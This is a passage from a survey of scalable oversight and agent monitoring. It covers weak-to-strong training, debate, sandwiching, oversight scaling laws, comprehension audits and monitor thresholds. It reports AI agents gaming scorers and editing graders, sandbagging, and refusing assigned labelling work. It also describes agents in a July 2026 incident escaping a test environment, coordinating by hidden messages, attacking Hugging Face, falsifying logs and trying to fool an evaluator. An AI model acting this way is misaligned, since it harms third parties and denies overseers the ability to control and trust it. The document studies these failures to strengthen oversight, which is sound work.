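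- **Flattery.** The prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points.
- **Politics.** The researchers asked which public statements were factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- **Rare dangers.** When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, most methods were poor at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. The best result came from an easy-to-hard method trained only on statements about which number is larger. It ranked a random pair correctly 87% of the time with a large model, but only 67% with a smaller one.
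- **Questions without an answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about maths.

Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better. Their main warning is that a model could learn the wrong concept without developers noticing, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

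The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a further risk of continuing to train on consistency, where a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Over a long run, the reward can rise without any gain in accuracy until the model gives stock answers. Different settings can delay this, but the answers still have no outside check.

### AI agents that looked for better methods

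Because performance gap recovered is a single number that a program can compute, researchers can also have AI agents try to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training on a dataset of chat preferences. Each agent received a different vague starting direction, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

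Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days (800 hours of combined work) for about $18,000. One of their successful methods estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, for instance because the student's answer stays the same however the question is worded, and corrects them before training.

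Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the two best methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. The best recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code, about twice as much as the methods tuned by people. The second recovered 75% on maths but made performance on code worse. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic suspects that the small gain was due to its simple way of asking the model for its preferences, and it tried only one method.

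The agents also found ways to raise the number without solving the problem:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or worked out which model had written each one and how often that model was right.
- Some trained with many random starting points and kept whichever scored best on the test.
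- Some extracted the answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up.

The team disqualified the entries it caught, but no one on the team had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 97% is probably partly due to fitting the test. The results on maths and code are better evidence that the methods work, though the researchers adjusted the settings for those tasks too.

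Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents also designed the measures, a hidden flaw in one would affect all the later research that relied on it.

### When nobody can judge the real task

Calculating the performance gap recovered requires gold labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. Hard-to-supervise tasks may have no such labels, so Bowkis and colleagues object that developers cannot directly measure whether training has generalised to the tasks where they most need it to.

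Without gold labels, how often a student model disagrees with its teacher does not show whether the student is more accurate. Suppose a teacher answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its student gives a different answer to 30% of them. The student is right 90% of the time if it disagrees only where the teacher is wrong, but 30% of the time if it disagrees only where the teacher is right.

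Training on an easier task may not solve the problem either. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can score its predictions. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict their results without learning much about honesty.

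One reply is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that the success of reinforcement learning from scarce or noisy rewards depends largely on what the model learned beforehand. Models whose reward levelled off quickly were often memorising answers that their written reasoning did not support. Training them on worked-out reasoning before reinforcement learning restored their ability to generalise. A developer can watch for an early plateau, but the study identified this sign on problems with known answers, and no existing theory can predict how far a model will generalise on a task that nobody can score.

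Developers could also train the model on weak labels and then check it with a slower but more reliable method, such as debate. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than using the slow method for training. If each careful judgement takes an hour, checking 300 outputs takes 300 hours, while matching the 50,000 comparisons used to train InstructGPT would take 50,000 hours. The method is also harder for the model to game if it is kept out of training, as with a lie detector. The check can still miss errors that the careful method shares with the weak labels, so developers first need to test the method on tasks with known answers.

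## Testing an oversight method before relying on it

Developers want oversight methods for work that nobody can reliably judge, but they can test those methods only on work that somebody can. A thorough test has these steps:

1. Choose tasks with gold judgements, preferably ones that also record what is wrong with each faulty answer.
2. Choose overseers who lack the expertise to do or check the tasks alone.
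3. Set baselines, including overseers without help and overseers who simply see the model's answer and its argument.
4. Run the method with an honest model, then with one that deliberately misleads the overseers.
5. Repeat the test with stronger models or weaker overseers, to see what happens as the gap in ability widens.
6. Measure accuracy, time, cost and calibration. Overseers are well calibrated if, for example, the answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
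7. Fix all the settings and repeat the test on new cases.

Published tests usually cover only some of these steps, and leaving one out can make a method look much better than it is.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, the language model GPT-3 seemed to know enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asked how people could get the best advice from a model that knows more than they do, and how they could tell that they had got it. Her proposal was sandwiching, which places the model between less capable overseers and more capable experts. A translation project would work like this:

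1. People fluent in English and French train a model to translate, which shows how good it can become.
2. People who know only one of the languages try to train a model that does as well. They can use a dictionary, a model that explains its choices in simple terms, or a way of splitting up the work.
3. The researchers compare the two models.

If 60% of the translations are correct when the second group has no help, 75% when it uses the method and 90% when the fluent speakers do the training, the method closes half the gap. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this measure to study people who want software but cannot fully specify it or check the result. It warns that reviewing a whole code base would be expensive and would mix misunderstandings of what people wanted with ordinary programming errors.

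In a discussion of her post, Cotra agreed that the experts should take no part in the second group's training. If researchers use expert verdicts to choose between versions of a method, the method depends on knowledge that developers won't have when they need it most.

Sandwiching requires someone who knows the right answers, so it cannot test oversight of a model whose output nobody can check. Cotra expects techniques that work in sandwiching tests to have a good chance of still working on models that outperform everyone, especially if similar techniques succeed in several fields. That is a reasonable hope, but sandwiching cannot confirm it, because a stronger model may make kinds of mistakes that no expert has seen and may produce more persuasive arguments for them.

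One commenter on the post doubted that even the ordinary version has a good solution. A business owner who hires a lawyer knows what the contract should achieve but not how to write it, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. People have faced this difficulty for centuries, yet the commenter still expects a business owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract. Cotra also accepts that her projects are not designed to expose a model that behaves well only during training.

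### Datasets with known flaws

The *FindTheFlaws* datasets from Recchia and colleagues, which include experts' notes on most of the errors, supply material for such tests.

| Field | Material | Reliable items |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Model answers to exam questions chosen to be difficult for models | 222 |
| Science | Correct and deliberately flawed solutions to graduate-level questions | 382 |
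| Mathematics | Correct and flawed solutions by models | 190 |
| Programming | Arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,266 |
| Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | Model answers that experts annotated sentence by sentence | 372 |

The notes let researchers test whether an overseer can explain a flaw, not just detect it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A method that improves overseers' verdicts but not their explanations may be teaching them to notice superficial signs of a bad answer, and relying on those signs could fail on harder problems.

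Researchers can also use the datasets for sandwiching without human overseers. A weak model such as Llama 3.3 70B plays the overseer, a stronger model plays the system being overseen, and the experts' notes serve as the gold judgements. This is fast and cheap, but people and models may be fooled in different ways. The best models of 2025 matched or beat the expert baselines on most tasks, so tests of today's strongest models need harder material.

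### Why open consultancy is the baseline to beat

Deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is a simple form of oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and takes questions from a weaker judge. In many debate experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas in open consultancy the model chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use this stronger baseline, which is also close to how developers already train models with RLHF.

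Whether a method seems to work can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time when it chooses for itself.

| Baseline | Calculation | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% | 65% |
| Open consultancy | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% | 77% |
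| Accept every answer | 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% | 90% |

A debate method with 75% accuracy would beat the first baseline by ten points, but the judge would be more accurate with open consultancy, and more accurate still by trusting the model completely.

A debate researcher who replied to Roger defended the random assignment. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can also be right 90% of the time by always accepting its answer, so it is hard to tell how much information an oversight method adds. Random assignment starts the judge at even odds, which makes differences between methods easier to measure. It therefore suits research into how debate works, but a developer deciding whether to adopt debate needs the comparison with open consultancy.

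That comparison needs more than overall accuracy, which does not show how many mistakes a judge catches. In part of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the stronger model chose its own answer and was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In open consultancy, judges found the model about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so they missed most of its errors. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more of the errors but also rejected more correct answers. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on questions about a text that the judge could not see. Developers have to decide how many correct answers they are willing to reject for each wrong one they catch.

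Roger and his critics also disagree about deceptive models. He argues that training a consultant to be convincing will push even a deceptive one towards the truth, as long as true answers are easier to defend. One critic replied that a non-expert who hears only one side might accept an argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and on another day accept one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge would hear both arguments and have to choose. To test whether Roger or the critic is right, researchers need a model that argues for false answers as well as true ones.

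### Whether a method rewards the truth

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They run each question twice, once with the agent defending the right answer and once with it defending a wrong one. After each run, the judge states how likely the defended answer is to be correct. Then

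agent score difference = log(probability given to the right answer) − log(probability given to the wrong answer)

Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent defends it, and gives the wrong answer 0.6 when the agent defends that instead. These probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. The difference between their logs is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so training with this method would reward honesty. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.75, the difference would be about −0.07, and training would reward lying.

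Judge accuracy can be high even when the judge cannot tell a lie from the truth. A judge who believed whatever the agent said would be over 90% accurate on a sample of school maths problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time. But the agent score difference would be 0, because the judge would assign a probability of 1 to the agent's answer whether the agent lied or told the truth.

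Sudhir and colleagues tested several methods on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. For these results they used a version of the measure equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it runs from −2 to 2.

| What the judge did before giving a verdict | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Answered alone, with the agent scored on whether it agreed | 1.24 |
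| Read one agent's argument | 1.23 |
| Questioned one agent (consultancy, four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Read a debate between two agents (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Letting the judge question a single agent made oversight much worse. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation gave the agent more chances to manipulate the judge. Debate did best, but only modestly better than a judge working alone, and the experiment was small. It also tested finished models, so it does not show how they would behave after training with the method.

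The agents lied because the researchers told them to. Kenton and colleagues note that developers have trained such models to be honest, which may make them poor liars. A model that learned to deceive during training might be more convincing, so these tests probably overstate how well the oversight methods work. Average results can also hide rare failures, since a method that rewards honesty on 99 questions could still reward a lie on the hundredth. Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future tests look at the worst cases as well.

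### Widening the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and gave the players Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer has rating O and the system has rating S, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

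Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. A rating 400 points below the system's gives it 9%.

The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to escape oversight. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily, and finally levels off. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

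| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find and vote out a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The more useful finding is that in Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable systems gained little. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the system much more than the overseer. A developer should prefer methods like Debate and Wargames, because improvements in AI then help the overseer more than the system it oversees.

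### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. How much a chain of overseers helps then depends on whether the game favours the overseer when both players are equally capable.

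| Number of steps | Success if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Success if neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | Less than 0.1% |

In the first case, a chain of four steps works much better than a single step because each overseer faces a system only slightly more capable than itself. Adding more steps eventually hurts, since each one adds another chance of failure, and even the best chain fails two times out of three. In the second case, dividing the gap into steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case, so a chain helps only when overseers already have an advantage.

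The total risk grows each time a developer repeats the process. If each round has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance that this happens within seven rounds is over 50%.

### How far the games resemble real oversight

The percentages are poor forecasts of how real oversight would go. In Wargames, the models only described their escape plans, and another language model judged whether the plans worked. More capable systems did not win more often, perhaps because all the models tried similar strategies. A real system would have to carry out its plan, but it might also find one that the judging model had not considered.

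The backdoors in Backdoor Code were in short programs and were often obvious to people. More capable models won more often because more of their altered programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Even the strongest models won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, which suggests that the 10% estimate depends heavily on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested.

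The estimates for chains also treat the steps as independent. In practice, a flaw that an overseer misses in one model may affect how that model judges its successor. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for chains, so nobody has yet observed whether errors grow or shrink along a real chain. Their framework is more useful for measuring whether overseers or the systems they oversee gain more from greater ability, and developers could repeat that measurement with realistic tasks.

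### The cost of reaching a target

Two systems can be equally accurate and need very different amounts of human attention. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the data company Scale AI, measure how much human review a system needs to reach a required level of reliability:

1. The developer sets a target and lists possible rules for sending cases to a person, such as all those in which the agent's confidence is below a certain level.
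2. Using one set of cases, the developer finds the cheapest rule that meets the target.
3. The developer fixes the rule and tests it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

Without the last step, the developer may pick a rule that did well only by luck. Even a rule with a true reliability of 80% needs about 400 new cases to score two standard errors above a 76% target.

The researchers tried this with 16 agent systems and 750 audits of medical records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

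The saving depends on how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It also depends on how long reviewers take and how many errors they miss, so the test has to use realistic reviewers.

### Use by AI companies

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in October that no leading AI company had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as a protocol. OpenAI's Codex reviewer is a form of assisted review in everyday use, but the companies' published work on debate and weak-to-strong training describes experiments. Companies disclose only part of how they train their models, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence about what they do internally.

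Bodkin and colleagues worry more about the amount of AI output people must check than about its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes written with AI. Cleaner code could explain some of the fall, but the fall is also consistent with reviewers paying less attention.

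Their proposed remedy is to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
2. The auditors study the work before telling the team, so that the team has little time to cram.
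3. The team explains the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to produce answers. At least one person has to understand each important part. Nobody has to explain aspects of a model's behaviour that the whole field does not understand.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands it. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions, but the company does not punish individuals.

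A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If they fail to understand only 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues see the audits as a complement to scalable oversight, since they could check whether people who use an oversight method still understand what they approve. Nobody has piloted the audits yet, and the auditors would depend on companies whose participation is currently voluntary. The audits also would not establish that the work is correct, because a team could explain every step of a safety experiment and still share the mistaken assumption behind it.

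## Monitoring agents while they work

Audits examine a sample of finished work. Between audits, an AI agent may take hundreds of actions an hour, and someone has to notice when one goes wrong. Developers now commonly give this job to a language model, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, while ordinary security software monitors the network.

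### Before, alongside or afterwards

A monitor can check an action before it runs, check it while the agent carries on, or review the whole job afterwards. The number of actions that get through depends on the total delay:

actions before a correction = actions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop the agent)

Suppose an agent takes 500 consequential actions an hour, such as changing files or sending messages. If a reviewer first reads the log after eight hours, the agent will have taken 4,000 actions before the first correction.

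| When the monitor checks | Cost in speed | Actions taken before a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action, taking 5 seconds | About 42 extra minutes per hour of work | None, if the monitor recognises the problem |
| Alongside, with a verdict after one minute | None until the monitor steps in | About 8 |
| After eight hours | None | 4,000 |

Checking an agent's actions before they run prevents the most harm, but the monitor has the least information at that point. An agent that copies a customer list into a new folder may be making a backup. If it emails the folder to a stranger an hour later, a reviewer who reads the whole log can see what the copy was for.

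Developers can combine the three by holding only the actions that are hard to undo. If one action in ten is hard to undo, five-second checks add about four minutes to each hour of work. A person could not do those checks alone, because 50 checks at two minutes each would take 100 minutes. An automatic monitor therefore has to approve most of the held actions and refer only a few to a person.

### Setting the threshold for a referral

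If the threshold for referring an action is too low, the agent spends its time waiting. If it is too high, harmful actions get through. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts the threshold as results come in:

1. The agent lists several possible actions and gives each a score for usefulness. The list always includes a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.
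2. Several overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, also score each action. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default.
3. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty. The number λ sets how cautious the system is.
4. After the action, the system learns whether it caused a violation and updates λ.

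The update rule is

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the target is the violation rate that the developer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose installing a software update has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 4, while deferring has a usefulness of 2 and no penalty. With λ = 1, installing scores 6 and the agent installs the update. With λ = 3, installing scores −2 and the agent defers. If the target violation rate is 5% and η is 0.2, each violation raises λ by 0.19 and each safe action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one action in 20 is a violation.

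Adding up all the updates shows why the method keeps to its target:

violation rate = target + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × number of actions)

Once λ is high enough, the agent always defers. If deferring is safe, λ then stops rising, so the last term shrinks as the number of actions grows. If λ starts at 1 and never goes above 3, the violation rate is at most 6% over 1,000 actions, though it could reach 15% over the first 100. These limits hold even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent faces.

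Overman and Bayati tested the method on software repairs, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was working against its users. They also tried it on text games that record unethical choices. In both tests the violation rate came close to the target.

The method depends on timely, correct feedback after each action. If results arrive eight hours late, an agent that takes 500 actions an hour will take its first 4,000 actions at the starting value of λ. If the evaluator misses a fifth of the violations, a recorded rate of 5% means a true rate of about 6.3%. The guarantee limits how often violations happen, not how bad they are. At 500 actions an hour, a 5% target allows 25 violations an hour, which may be tolerable for clumsy edits but not for deleted databases. Actions that could do serious harm therefore need approval every time.

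### Why most alarms are false

Misbehaviour is usually rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, each a full record of one agent's run, and the agent misbehaved in 100 of them. The monitor catches 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

real cases flagged = 100 × 80% = 80

false alarms = 99,900 × 5% = 4,995

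Only about one flag in 63 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 850 hours to find 80 real cases, and the monitor would still miss another 20. If the monitor could also block actions, an agent that takes 500 sound actions an hour would face about 25 needless interruptions an hour.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad transcripts. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of good transcripts and caught 50% of bad ones, reviewers would get 50 real cases and about 100 false ones. Keeping the original threshold and sending every flagged transcript to a second monitor with the same error rates would leave 64 real cases and about 250 false ones, if the two monitors' mistakes were unrelated. AI models often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

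### How well AI models audit transcripts

The error rates in that example are realistic. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, retested AI auditors on transcripts that METR had collected from agents working on its software and research tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled part of the collection for misbehaviour, so Hall and Thompson could check the auditors' judgements against those labels. The auditors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used in its original test, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

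With the threshold set so that auditors wrongly flagged 5% of good transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In one easy case, OpenAI's o3 had altered its grading program so that every answer would pass, and had described the plan in its written reasoning. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking.

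The sandbagging figure needs more caution because most of these cases were artificial. Researchers usually produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task, then removing the instruction from its written reasoning. A model that underperforms without being told to may leave different traces. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have worked, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

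Hall and Thompson conclude that today's auditors are not good enough when nearly every case of misbehaviour must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. An overseer can correct the estimate for known error rates, just as they would after testing an evaluator on a gold set.

In the example, the monitor flags 5.075% of the transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.075 percentage points, and dividing that by the 75-point gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate gives the correct share of 0.1%.

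When misbehaviour is this rare, though, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. An overseer who put the false-alarm rate at 4.9% instead of 5% would estimate that 0.23% of transcripts were bad, more than twice the true figure. If 10% of the transcripts were bad, the same mistake would change the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. For rare misbehaviour, it is safer to have people check a random sample of the flagged transcripts. They would find about eight real cases among 500 flagged transcripts, enough to estimate roughly how many the monitor caught, but probably one or none among 500 transcripts drawn at random from the whole collection.

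### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, feedback came too late to stop a serious breach. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found a way to leave messages for each other, got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

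METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and models often cheat in that situation. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it, largely to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

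The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had found the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents put great effort into fooling this imagined evaluator, and the monitoring in place failed to stop them.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates on which people noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) list most of them. The entry for 4 July comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI staff.

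| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the agents' messages and let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw behind it |
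| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face was at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI therefore learned of the breach about a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who the attacker was, as Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). According to Willison, OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

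Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, so even a daily review might have come too late to prevent it. But people had seen the warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The longest delay was between noticing the behaviour and deciding to stop it. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

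The decision of 27 June was harder to get right at the time than it seems now. Agents passing notes may have looked like a curiosity, and staff who deal with many false alarms learn to dismiss most alarms. Clear rules made in advance would reduce the need for judgement under pressure. For example, a company could require that any internet contact from a closed test halts the test until someone has explained it.

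Feedback also failed in training, where an automated score encouraged the kind of behaviour that a monitor would later have to catch. Sabin reports that in one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but got hold of the original, copied the answer and received full credit.

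OpenAI reported that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason not to block hacking inside the test, but OpenAI could have monitored only for activity outside the test without affecting the results.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits, starting on 29 July. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most very long and often many millions of tokens. If the average were 3 million tokens, one person reading full-time would need almost a century to read them all.

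The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR calls them "often-unreliable" and describes several kinds of error:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
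- The analysis agents often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described how an attacker had submitted a harmful change under an innocent-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying it was.

The third error is systematic, so more analysis of the same kind would not remove it. It may make the attackers seem better intentioned than they were. The analysis agents were also copies of one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that these agents were lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

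People checked the agents' work where they could. For example, to estimate how much of the agents' activity on the message board their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of it. Spot checks like this work well for questions with definite answers, but are less helpful for a summary of an agent's motives, which a person can judge only after reading much of the transcript.

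In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. All the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Reviewers might not be able to detect a more skilful forgery, so they need a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as a log of network traffic. That record also needs protection, since the agents at one point obtained credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

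The investigation was also limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes this. The investigators think that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But without AI help, the investigators could not have studied so much material before publishing on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The realistic choice was between a somewhat unreliable account within weeks and a better one much later.

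### Stopping agents sooner

OpenAI has since shortened the last part of the delay. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, an agent that takes 500 actions an hour takes about five more, and a group of 700 such agents takes about 3,400. The same halt time therefore allows much more harm when many agents act together.

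The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order to stop. In June, staff looked at the alert and decided not to stop the evaluation, so a faster halt would have made no difference. OpenAI's other changes address delays before that order. It now monitors the agents' written reasoning more closely and has a central process for responding to incidents. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. This removes the wait for a decision, but it also means that every false alarm interrupts a training run. That trade-off is reasonable if false alarms are rare and the behaviour is never legitimate.

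AISI had its own incident during a test of hacking skills. In a small number of runs, AI agents used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest evaluations of this kind. It then tightened its controls on internet access, redesigned the tests and began to monitor evaluations in real time. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

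Real-time monitoring catches problems sooner, provided the monitor can still recognise them. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Poor work that breaks no rule

A monitor that looks for forbidden actions can miss a model that does its job badly. For example, a model that objects to a safety research task might hide its objection and abandon a solution that works, or report an obstacle that does not exist. An open refusal would be much better feedback, because the developer would learn of the objection at once and could give the work to someone else.

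Each step in such a transcript can look innocent. Capable programmers also abandon solutions and run into obstacles, so a monitor that reads only one transcript may have no good reason to raise an alarm. The developer can learn more by giving the same model matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and comparing the results. For example, the model might complete 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose is safety research and 16% when it is making models more capable. For that difference to be two standard errors above zero, the developer would need about 250 independent graded items for each purpose.

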